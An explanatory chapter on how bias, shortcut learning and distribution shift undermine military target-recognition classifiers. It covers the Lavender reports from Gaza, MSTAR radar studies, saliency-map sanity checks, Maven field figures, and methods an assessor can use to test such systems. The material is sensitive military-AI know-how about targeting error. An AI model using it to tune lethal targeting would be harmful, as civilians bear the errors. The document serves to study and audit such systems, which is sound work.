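Sometimes a label contains an assumption about people. *Bias in Military AI* (2024), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the example of assuming that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets, and refers to earlier research on drone warfare. If intelligence staff had labelled past cases on this assumption, a classifier would learn to treat age, sex and location as signs that someone is a fighter. A second labeller who shared the assumption would agree with the first, so agreement between labellers shows only that they are consistent.

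### Health costs as a proxy for illness

Many US hospitals use software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The product predicted what each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and the hospital treated that prediction as a measure of need.

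The inputs did not include race, but at the score that brought automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The researchers calculated that closing this gap would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, so an audit that only compared predicted with actual costs would have shown almost nothing wrong. The bias came from using cost as a measure of need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less per year because they received less of it. Poverty keeps some people from seeing a doctor, and distrust or doctors' prejudices can reduce treatment further.

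Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models that differed only in their labels. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent.

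Designers can therefore correct this kind of bias if they have a better measure to train the classifier on. The hospital had diagnoses and blood tests, but an armed force that uses phone contacts as a proxy for membership of an armed group may have no comparable data to check them against.

### Decisions that produce their own evidence

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police patrolled one more heavily last year and recorded 60 offences there and 40 in the other. A program then sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, where they record 100 new offences each month. That district accounts for 80 per cent of all records after one month and 87 per cent after two. The records appear to support the program's forecast more strongly each month, although both districts still have the same amount of crime.

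Victims' reports would weaken this loop because they arrive from both districts. Drug offences seldom have a victim who calls the police, so they are a good way to test for the loop. In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a published policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have directed police towards Black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When they assumed that extra patrols would find extra crime, the forecasts focused even more on the same places. Because this was a simulation on past records, it shows how the loop can work but doesn't show what happened in Oakland.

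A military classifier can become biased simply because surveillance drones go where the software expects fighters. The drones will find more suspicious activity there than in unwatched places. If staff also record everyone killed in an approved strike as a confirmed fighter, each mistaken strike adds false examples of fighters to the training data for the next version.

### Removing one bias can create another

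As with the hospital software, deleting a sensitive input does not remove a bias. A company can instead delete a category that its classifier misapplies, but then the classifier cannot apply that category correctly either. In June 2015 a Black software developer found that Google Photos, which sorts pictures by content, had labelled photographs of him and a friend "Gorillas". Google apologized and removed the label. Outsiders could not tell whether the cause was too few photographs of Black people in the training data, bad labels or something else. When journalists tested the service years later, it still did not identify gorillas in photographs.

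That was a sensible trade-off for a photo album. But if a weapon designer deleted a troublesome category such as "ambulance", the classifier would sort every ambulance into one of the remaining categories, possibly "armoured vehicle".

Other conflicts between corrections are mathematical, and no amount of care avoids them. The best-known example concerns COMPAS, a program that rates how likely a defendant in a US court is to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had received high-risk ratings nearly twice as often as white ones who did not. The maker answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, and that one led to the other. Her relation is:

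false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, PPV ("positive predictive value") is the precision and FNR is the false negative rate. True positives make up a share *p*(1 − FNR) of everyone. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive, so multiplying by this ratio gives the share of everyone who are false positives. Dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share who are non-targets, gives the false positive rate.

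Suppose a classifier has a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 on two roads, each with 1,000 vehicles.

| | Road with base rate 0.5 | Road with base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 500 | 200 |
| Found | 400 | 160 |
| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| Other vehicles | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly marked | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A mark is equally reliable on both roads, but a civilian driver on the first is four times as likely to receive one. If the designers improve the classifier on the first road so that its false positive rate there is also 5 per cent and it still finds 400 military vehicles, it wrongly marks 25 vehicles and its precision rises to 94 per cent. Precision on the second road stays at 80 per cent. Civilian drivers on both roads then run the same risk of being wrongly marked, but a mark is less reliable on the second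 road. Only equal base rates or a classifier without errors would remove this conflict.

In the court data, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If precision and false negative rates had been equal for both groups, the relation would give a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because the false negative rates also differed.

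For a weapon, the false positive rate measures the risk that a civilian who is present will be marked as a target, and precision measures how far a commander can trust a mark. If a maker reports only that one of them is equal across places, the other may still differ. Both depend on the labels. Loftus, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that a classifier can satisfy either kind of equality and still preserve a bias already in the recorded outcomes. For example, if police catch a larger share of the offenders in one group than in another, the measured base rates are wrong.

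### What armed forces have to train on

Images of enemy equipment are hard to collect. A new type of vehicle may appear in only a few dozen pictures, perhaps taken at a parade, where it is clean and in sunlight. Images of some events are even rarer. Datasets often lack enough examples of people who are surrendering or wounded, according to SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025).

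Designers can fill some of the gap with simulated images. A graphics program can draw the vehicle from every angle and in any weather, and the label is always right because the program put the vehicle there. But the images vary only in ways somebody thought to program. If nobody modelled a lorry with a missing door and a mattress on the roof, the classifier will not process an image of one until the weapon is in use.

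Recordings from earlier wars contain real dirt and damage, but they show the vehicles, clothing and landscape of another place. Even data from the same country goes out of date once fighting begins. SIPRI cites research that found the share of people with disabilities rose from around 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent in conflict. Displaced families also travel at different hours and by different roads, so software trained on pre-war traffic may classify their movements as unusual.

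Military labels are harder to check than those in any of the civilian cases. An analyst may label a house as a command post based on an aerial image and an intercepted call. Usually nobody visits the house to confirm the label, and a strike may destroy the evidence.

### SIPRI's study of bias in military AI

SIPRI's August 2025 study examines how such bias could harm people and what the laws of war require of those who use the software. It draws on published research, five interviews and a February 2025 workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical systems. It identifies plausible failures but contains no measured error rates, so it does not show how common they are.

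SIPRI describes two routes to harm, the first of which is that the system misidentifies a protected person as a target. A model trained on examples of young men moving in armed groups may classify guests firing into the air at a celebration as targets. The system may treat a prepaid phone as a sign of membership in an armed group, even where most civilians use prepaid phones too. A person with a hearing or intellectual disability may not respond to a warning, and the software may classify the lack of response as hostile.

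Biased data can also cause a system to miss people. Software trained without images of wheelchairs may not detect the people who use them. Software that estimates the number of civilians in a district from phone activity will undercount poor families who have no phone. These errors do not select targets, but they lead a commander who weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage to underestimate the harm.

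Workshop participants compared munitions that recognize weapons depots with munitions that recognize temporary command centres. Both relied on shape, layout and building materials, which vary between regions. Participants considered the command centres riskier, because software may mistake a religious gathering at a building for enemy activity. Most of the experts wanted to keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and limit their targets to objects that are military by nature. Their view agrees with the ICRC's position on objects and adds a reason for it, which is that representative data are harder to collect in more varied and changeable surroundings.

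To build a dataset that represents a local population well, somebody has to photograph and record that population, and some of the experts raised surveillance as a drawback. More local data may reduce mistakes about people who never agreed to supply it. SIPRI concludes that developers can reduce bias but not eliminate it, and that limits on use must address the remaining risk.

An armed force can breach its legal duty to take precautions through negligence. SIPRI suggests that selecting data carelessly, such as by relying only on Western media, could count as negligence. In *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, SIPRI researchers Bruun and Bo (2025) expect bias to take subtler forms than policy debates suggest.

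### Lavender

The most discussed military case is Lavender, a decision-support system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected fighters. Abraham (2024) described it in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

According to these sources, the military designed Lavender to mark all suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones. +972 Magazine reported that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists without having to examine why the software had chosen a person or look at the raw intelligence. One source said that staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to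 make sure the person was male.

Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because it proposed people as targets and officers approved the attacks. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* distinguishes it from Habsora, which identified buildings, and from Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when a marked person returned home. Press accounts sometimes merge the three programs, which could fail in different ways. Lavender could mark the wrong person, while a mistake about who was at home could lead to the deaths of people whom no program had marked.

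The reported check could find very few of Lavender's possible errors. It would catch a woman marked as a male fighter but not a man marked wrongly, and software that looks for male fighters will mostly confuse them with other men. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. In a list that long, each percentage point of error means 370 people wrongly marked.

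A classifier's output depends on who labelled the training examples and where the military set the threshold. If labellers count a fighter's driver as a fighter, a test that uses the same labels will treat the system as correct when it classifies another driver as a fighter. Outsiders can learn little from the system's error rate unless they know what its owner counted as an error.

Much of this case remains unverified. The figure of 37,000 is the number of people marked, not the number attacked or killed, and the 20-second figure comes from one source. Fortune (2024) reported that +972 had shared its accounts with the Guardian, so the two outlets' stories do not independently confirm each other. SIPRI's references on the military use of AI include a press release of 18 June 2024 in which the Israeli military described its use of data technologies in intelligence work. To settle the matter,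 an independent reviewer would need the training labels, the thresholds in force on each date and a random sample of the people marked.

### What an assessor should ask for

First, the maker should be able to state where, when and with what sensor each set of images was recorded, and which images are simulated. The experts whom SIPRI consulted also wanted operators to know how the developers had labelled the data and how the system had performed in tests. Some government representatives said they would never buy a system whose training data they could not inspect. That position may be difficult to uphold, because many military systems build on large general-purpose models from private companies, and the weapon's maker may not know what data they were trained on.

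The assessor also needs error rates by group and by place, with the number of examples behind each. These should include both the false positive rate and the precision, since one can be equal across places while the other is not. They should also cover combinations of characteristics. *Gender Shades* found its highest error rates among darker-skinned women, and separate averages for women and for darker-skinned people would have hidden part of the gap. For a munition, such a combination might be old lorries in snow. If the maker's test set has too few examples of it, the assessor should have a new set built, as Buolamwini and Gebru did.

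People who did not produce the labels should check them by relabelling a random sample without seeing the original answers. They should also relabel an additional sample from the rare categories, where a few mistakes do the most damage. They need better information than the first labellers had, such as photographs from the ground. The most reliable examples are vehicles that the assessor's own side placed in view of the sensor, because that side knows what they are.

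For some categories, nobody can determine the correct labels. If no one can establish which people in a set of recordings were fighters out of uniform, the assessor cannot measure how accurately a classifier finds such fighters, and has good reason to refuse any target profile that relies on the classifier to find them.

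## Finding out what the classifier has learned

People who teach machine learning often tell a story about an army that trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network correctly classified every test photograph, including ones not used in training, but failed completely on a new batch. Somebody finally noticed that the photographers had taken all the original pictures with tanks on sunny days and all those without tanks on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

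No source confirms this story. Gwern Branwen, who collected versions of it for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, traced its citations back no further than retellings from the early 1990s. The versions disagree about whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and about whether the sunny pictures were the ones with tanks or the ones without.

The story probably grew out of a question at a conference. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in the early 1960s about a network that detected tanks, and suggesting that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen thinks the talk described work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a paper on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs in 1964. They mention no such failure in it, and their method removed overall brightness from the photographs, so it may not have been capable of this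 mistake. The Army then classified the project's final reports, which left the rumour without a rebuttal.

Branwen also argues that the story exaggerates the danger, because developers now randomly vary the brightness of training images and often start from a network already trained on a million varied photographs. If systems in use often failed this way, people would cite real examples instead of a legend. Real examples do exist, however, and one involves the images researchers have used for decades to test the recognition of military vehicles.

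### Why an ordinary test misses the error

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Suppose an army photographs 1,000 armoured vehicles, 95 per cent of them on a muddy training ground and the rest on tarmac. It also photographs 1,000 lorries, 95 per cent on tarmac and the rest on mud. A classifier that responds only to the ground would classify 95 per cent of these images correctly, so a classifier trained on them may well learn to rely on the ground instead of the turret.

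Engineers usually set aside a random sample of the images for testing. In a sample of 400, about 380 will pair the vehicle with its usual ground, so the classifier scores 95 per cent again. This test can show that a classifier has memorized individual images, but not that it relies on a shortcut present in both the training and test images. In a village where both kinds of vehicle use both kinds of road equally, the same classifier would be right half the time, and it would mark every lorry on a muddy track as a target.

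### A pneumonia detector that recognized the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). They used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2 per cent of the NIH images and 1.0 per cent of the Indiana images.

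The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached 0.931 on new images from the two sites combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone.

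The combined figure is higher because it includes comparisons between the hospitals. About nine in ten of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and eight in ten of those without it came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, therefore gives an AUC of 0.861. On the Indiana images, the network's AUC fell to 0.815. Only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, so that figure is uncertain, but even the top of its 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.885, is below the combined figure of 0.931.

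Another network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right about more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. This showed that the X-rays contained the information, but not that the pneumonia detector used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different splits of cases between the two hospitals. With a rate of 5 per cent at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

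One visible clue to the hospital was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions and tested whether a single region was enough to identify the hospital. In a sample of NIH images, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95 per cent confidence. Engineers who remove a visible shortcut may therefore leave many others in place.

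### A horse, an aeroplane and a jar of insects

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both performed well at recognizing horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a line of text in a lower corner naming their source. The older type of classifier relied on this tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag from horse pictures made almost no difference to the other classifier, a deep neural network, which responded to the horse and rider.

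The deep network had also learned a shortcut. It needed square images, so software padded the edges of rectangular ones, and in aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue sky. The network used the padding as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they inspected its results by eye, and found it only after a program sorted the results for the whole collection into groups.

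Careful people also create shortcuts by accident. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whom Branwen quotes, had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one box at a time, with one class in each box. Bubbles formed differently from day to day, and the classifier learned to recognize the bubbles. Dietterich's advice was to "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". An army would make the same mistake if it photographed all its tanks on Monday and all its lorries on Tuesday.

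### Military vehicles in radar images

The best-documented military case concerns synthetic aperture radar, which combines the echoes from along an aircraft's path into an image of the ground. It works at night and through cloud. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the radar beam doesn't reach. The surrounding ground appears as a speckled texture that engineers call clutter.

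Sandia National Laboratory in the United States collected a set of such images, known as MSTAR, in the 1990s. It shows ten vehicle types, including a T-72 tank, an anti-aircraft gun, a lorry and a bulldozer, and has been the main benchmark for radar recognition for more than 25 years. In the standard test, networks train on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointed down at 17 degrees, then classify 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks classify about 99 per cent correctly.

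In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) recounts that Schumacher and colleagues warned in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well by using clutter shared by the training and test images. Other researchers later trained a network on clutter alone, and it named the right vehicle in over 40 per cent of images, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

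Shaya repeated the experiment with a modern network. He blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these frames identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time. Blanking out a smaller square of 64 by 64 pixels raised the score only to 74.9 per cent, so the clues were not confined to the ground right beside the vehicle.

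A classifier can identify a tank from the surrounding grass because of how the researchers recorded the images. The sites were all flat grassland, but Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the height, density and moisture of the plants affect the radar echoes. They found that the ratio of vehicle brightness to background clutter brightness varied between vehicle types, and that each type had nearly the same ratio in the training and test images. When they rescaled the clutter to remove this difference, the networks depended less on the clutter, though large networks still used its texture.

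Li and colleagues also measured how much ordinary networks, trained on whole images, depend on each part. They divided the images into target (T), shadow (S) and clutter (C), and replaced parts with noise. A part's contribution, called its Shapley value, is the average change in the score for the correct vehicle when that part is revealed, taken over every order in which the three parts can appear. For clutter it is:

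⅓[*v*(C) − *v*(nothing)] + ⅙[*v*(C,T) − *v*(T)] + ⅙[*v*(C,S) − *v*(S)] + ⅓[*v*(C,T,S) − *v*(T,S)]

Here *v* is the score when only the listed parts are visible. Across eight networks with test accuracies between 93 and 98 per cent, clutter supplied between 27 and 50 per cent of the total contribution. The most accurate network had the highest clutter share, at 50 per cent, and the vehicle supplied only 27 per cent. These shares depend partly on the noise used to replace the hidden parts, so they are better for comparing networks than as exact quantities.

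Researchers disagree about how much the background harms recognition on the standard test. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports that networks trained on the vehicle alone did significantly better than those trained on whole MSTAR images. Shaya found almost no difference, with 98.5 per cent accuracy for the vehicle alone and 99.1 per cent for the whole image.

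The harm was clearer on ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of surroundings. When training and test images came from the same places, the background helped Shaya's network, which could identify 63.3 per cent of vehicles from the background alone, against 2.5 per cent by guessing. When the network trained in two simple settings and was tested in three cluttered ones, the background misled it. It scored 22.8 per cent on whole images and 30.8 per cent on images with the background removed.

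The radar work gives mixed support to Branwen's hope that broad earlier training reduces reliance on shortcuts. Li and colleagues found that earlier training on photographs made one network depend less on clutter. But Shaya found that SARATR-X, a network already trained on about 180,000 radar images, correctly named 79.2 per cent of MSTAR vehicles from the frame of ground, compared with 73.3 per cent for his first network. The two networks scored the same on whole images.

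A classifier can also use the angle of view as a shortcut. In another of Shaya's experiments, 30 vehicle types had training images taken at both 15 and 60 degrees, while ten types had images at 15 degrees only. The network correctly identified 9.0 per cent of the 60-degree images of those ten types, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had training images at 60 degrees. It labelled 89.5 per cent of them as one of the other 30 types, apparently because it had learned to associate a steep view with those types. An army that can photograph its own vehicles from every angle, but an enemy's from only a few, would create the same imbalance in its training data.

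These studies establish that a score of 99 per cent on MSTAR does not show that a classifier recognizes vehicles. They do not show that any weapon in service recognizes grass instead, because MSTAR is a research collection. Shaya's study is a preprint by a single researcher, though its MSTAR results agree with earlier work.

### Equal test scores, different classifiers

An assessor cannot assume that two classifiers built in the same way have the same faults. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that they often do not. Underspecification means that many different models do equally well on the test data but behave differently in use. Engineers cannot tell these models apart by their test scores, so which one they get is a matter of chance.

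What a classifier learns depends partly on the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and other arbitrary details of training. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of the same model that differed only in choices such as the seed, then gave them stress tests, which use specially chosen inputs to check a particular behaviour. A stress test may compare results between groups, alter all the images in some way, or change one feature of an image to see whether the answer changes. The researchers tested systems that process photographs, medical images, text and health records, and in all four areas, copies with equivalent scores on the ordinary test differed on the stress tests. Some copies had learned different shortcuts from the same data.

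Suppose a maker trains five copies of a vehicle classifier and each scores 95 per cent on the ordinary test. On pictures of vehicles in snow, they score 91, 88, 84, 70 and 62 per cent. A maker who had trained only the last copy could not tell from the ordinary test that it would do so badly in snow. If all five had scored about 65 per cent, the likely cause would be a fault in the data that every copy had learned. Shaya seems to have exposed such a shared fault by changing the surroundings. His three copies fell from 96.8 per cent to 22.8, with a standard deviation of less than one point between them.

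If copies of the classifier trained from different random seeds all share a fault, the maker needs new data or a new design. If the copies disagree, the maker can select one that passes the stress tests, and D'Amour and colleagues found that better behaviour need not reduce the ordinary test score. But if the maker tries many seeds and reports only the best result, that copy may have done well by luck, so the assessor should repeat the stress test on images the maker has never had.

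Underspecification also means that approval should apply to only one exact set of weights, because a classifier retrained on the same data to the same score may rely on different features. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) says more generally that evidence from an earlier configuration of an AI system may no longer hold after a change, so engineers must retest the parts the change affects.

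### What heat maps can and cannot prove

A heat map colours each part of an image according to its influence on the classifier's score. The simplest method calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, using the same kind of calculation that training applies to weights. If the map for a tank highlights the grass, a reviewer has good reason to suspect a shortcut. Heat maps exposed the source tag on the horse pictures. A 2018 study that Shaya cites used one on an MSTAR network with 97.6 per cent accuracy and found that the network relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles.

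The map can mislead, however. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods of making these maps in two ways. They first replaced a network's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything it has learned, and checked whether the map changed. They also compared the maps of a properly trained network with those of a network trained on shuffled labels, which could only memorize its examples. A map that explains what a network has learned should change greatly in both tests.

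The simple pixel method passed, as did Grad-CAM, which calculates influence in one of the network's last layers. Two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed. Their maps stayed the same even when every weight was random, and the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. A map that traces a tank may therefore reflect only the edges in the photograph. Some other methods gave maps that still looked right although their numerical values had changed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing.

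Failing these tests is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the random-weights test depends on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained two objects and only one of them determined the label. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both of Adebayo's tests to software that locates objects as well as naming them, which is closer to what a munition must do.

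A more direct check is to plant a shortcut and see whether the method finds it. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in 2016 by deliberately training a classifier to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. Almost everyone who saw explanations of its predictions identified the snow. Branwen notes that others now retell this experiment as an accident, much like the tank story. An assessor could ask a maker to train a copy of its classifier on images with a small mark in the corner of every tank picture, and reject any heat map that does not highlight the mark.

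Even a sound heat map shows only which part of an image influenced the classifier, not which feature in that part it responded to. A bright patch over a turret could mean that the classifier responds to the turret's shape, its paint or a number stencilled on it. Heat maps can also reveal problems only in the images that somebody examines, which is why the aeroplane padding went unnoticed.

Some recent designs build the explanation into the classifier. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents HiT, a network that processes an image as small patches and lets a reviewer trace its answer to individual patches. The resulting maps changed greatly when the researchers randomized the network's weights, so they depend on what it has learned. They are better evidence than maps added afterwards by a method that fails this test, but the maker has to adopt such a design from the start, and a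 reviewer still has to work out what in a patch influenced the answer.

### Erasing the vehicle: a worked example

If a maker offers a classifier for ten vehicle types that scores 99 per cent on test images, an assessor can ask the maker to erase the vehicle from every training and test image, train the same design again, and report the new score. Shaya obtained the results below on the MSTAR dataset.

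| What the images contain | Correct |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% |
| Ground only (central 96 × 96 pixels erased) | 73.3% |
| Vehicle and the ground close to it (central 64 × 64 pixels kept) | 98.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 10% |

The assessor should first compare the erased score with the score for guessing. A random pick among ten types is right 10 per cent of the time. MSTAR has more images of some types than of others, so always naming the most common type would score somewhat higher, but still far below 73.3 per cent. Imbalance matters much more in the earlier road example, where 1 vehicle in 100 was military. A classifier there could label every erased image "not military" and be right 99 per cent of the time without using the background. In such a case the assessor needs equal numbers of each category, or a separate detection rate for each.

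Some of the network's correct answers may be lucky guesses. If the ground identifies the vehicle in a share *k* of images and the network guesses evenly among the ten types in the rest, then 0.733 = *k* + 0.1(1 − *k*), so *k* is about 0.70. The ground therefore gives the same accuracy as identifying the vehicle with certainty in about 70 per cent of the images and guessing in the rest.

The erased score comes from a new network trained only on the ground. It measures how much information the ground contains, not how much of it the maker's classifier uses, so it does not show that 70 per cent of the maker's score comes from the ground. The central square alone gives 98.5 per cent, so the ground and the vehicle each contain enough information for a high score, and the maker's classifier could be using either or both.

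To measure that, the assessor has to change the images given to the finished classifier. Shaya cites an experiment in which Belloni and colleagues did this with an MSTAR classifier that was 98 per cent accurate. Its accuracy fell to 33 per cent when they removed the clutter and to 27 per cent when they removed the vehicle. Both parts clearly mattered, but some of the fall may be because a blank area is unlike anything in the training images.

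Swapping backgrounds avoids the blank area. The assessor cuts out each vehicle and pastes it on to ground from an image of another type. If 550 of 1,000 answers then match the vehicle, 350 match the type that originally stood on that ground and 100 match neither, the ground determined the answer in those 350 images. Pasting can leave visible seams, so the assessor should also paste vehicles on to ground from other images of the same type. If accuracy stays near 99 per cent on these images, the seams did not cause the errors. Shaya reports that when Geng and colleagues swapped the background clutter in MSTAR test images, accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 per cent.

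The shape of the erased area can also reveal the type of vehicle. If the software erases a tight outline, a long gap suggests a long vehicle, so Shaya erased a square of fixed size instead. On ATRNet-STAR, where vehicles are not always centred, he also trained a network on the position of the square alone, and it scored 5.2 per cent, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. When he kept the square and removed everything else, about two-thirds of what remained was ground and shadow, because the square was 80 by 80 pixels and the typical vehicle in that collection fits in a box of 45 by 45. The background may therefore still have raised or lowered his "vehicle only" scores.

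If the classifier does little better than guessing when the vehicles are erased, that suggests it isn't relying on the background in these images. But if every picture of one type of launcher shows the same vehicle with the same dented door, the classifier may have learned the dent. Erasing the whole vehicle wouldn't reveal this, because it erases the dent too. The assessor would need pictures of other launchers of that type.

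When the classifier fails, the most reliable repair is to record new images with every type of vehicle parked on every kind of ground, in random order. If that is impossible, the maker can remove the background before training, but this may recover only a little of the lost accuracy. On ATRNet-STAR, the network trained only on the central square of each image scored 94.7 per cent in familiar surroundings and 30.8 per cent in new ones.

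## Checking performance and confidence in new conditions

Shaya's radar network lost most of its accuracy when the surroundings changed. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. The loss of accuracy is more dangerous when the classifier's confidence stays high, as it often does, because the scores can remain above the firing threshold and the weapon can still fire. An assessor therefore has to measure both accuracy and confidence in the new conditions.

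### Changes in appearance, in numbers and in meaning

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) sorts changes in conditions by what stays the same. Here, *x* is the sensor's input and *y* is the correct category.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes, but the right answer for any given input, *p*(*y*|*x*), does not. For example, snow changes how a tank looks, but the correct label is still "tank". The shift can also come from a loose camera mount that blurs the picture, or from a software module that reads a temperature as Celsius when the rest of the system works in Fahrenheit.

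In a label shift, the share of each category, *p*(*y*), changes, but each category looks the same as before. Suppose civilians flee along the road in the earlier example, and the number of non-military vehicles triples to 29,700 while the number of military ones stays at 100. The same classifier now wrongly marks 1,485 civilian vehicles as military, and its precision falls from 16 to 6 per cent, although it is no worse at recognizing either type of vehicle. Hodge and colleagues also count the arrival of a category that was missing from training as a label shift. The classifier cannot label members of that category correctly.

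In a concept shift, the right answer changes even though the inputs stay the same. If an army takes over city buses to carry troops to the front, some buses become lawful targets without looking any different. When a ceasefire begins, every tank stops being a lawful target. Software that monitors the camera images cannot detect this kind of shift, because nothing in the images has changed, so a person has to change the target profile or withdraw the weapon.

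These three changes often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, a winter offensive may bring both snow and more tanks. The snow calls for new training images, while a known change in the base rate of tanks may need only a new threshold.

### What the military figures report

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its own accuracy at 90 per cent. He blamed the training data.

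The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result does not show which change lowered the accuracy. Simpson also did not say how many images the test used or what counted as a correct answer. A program that found only one missile in four could be described as 25 per cent accurate, and so could one that found every missile but made three false detections for each. The first would miss threats, and the second would waste munitions or kill bystanders. Air Force Times has since repeated the figures as a result "in real conditions", but Defense One describes only a test.

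Maven, a Pentagon programme, began in 2017 by looking for objects in drone video and grew into a decision-support system that combines many kinds of intelligence. *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (Government Executive, 2017) reports that in its first days in the field, Maven correctly identified people, cars and buildings about 60 per cent of the time, and that this rose to about 80 per cent after just over a week and several software updates.

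Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and that its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the opening of that report, which describes a 2020 exercise. The software picked out a decommissioned tank, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher.

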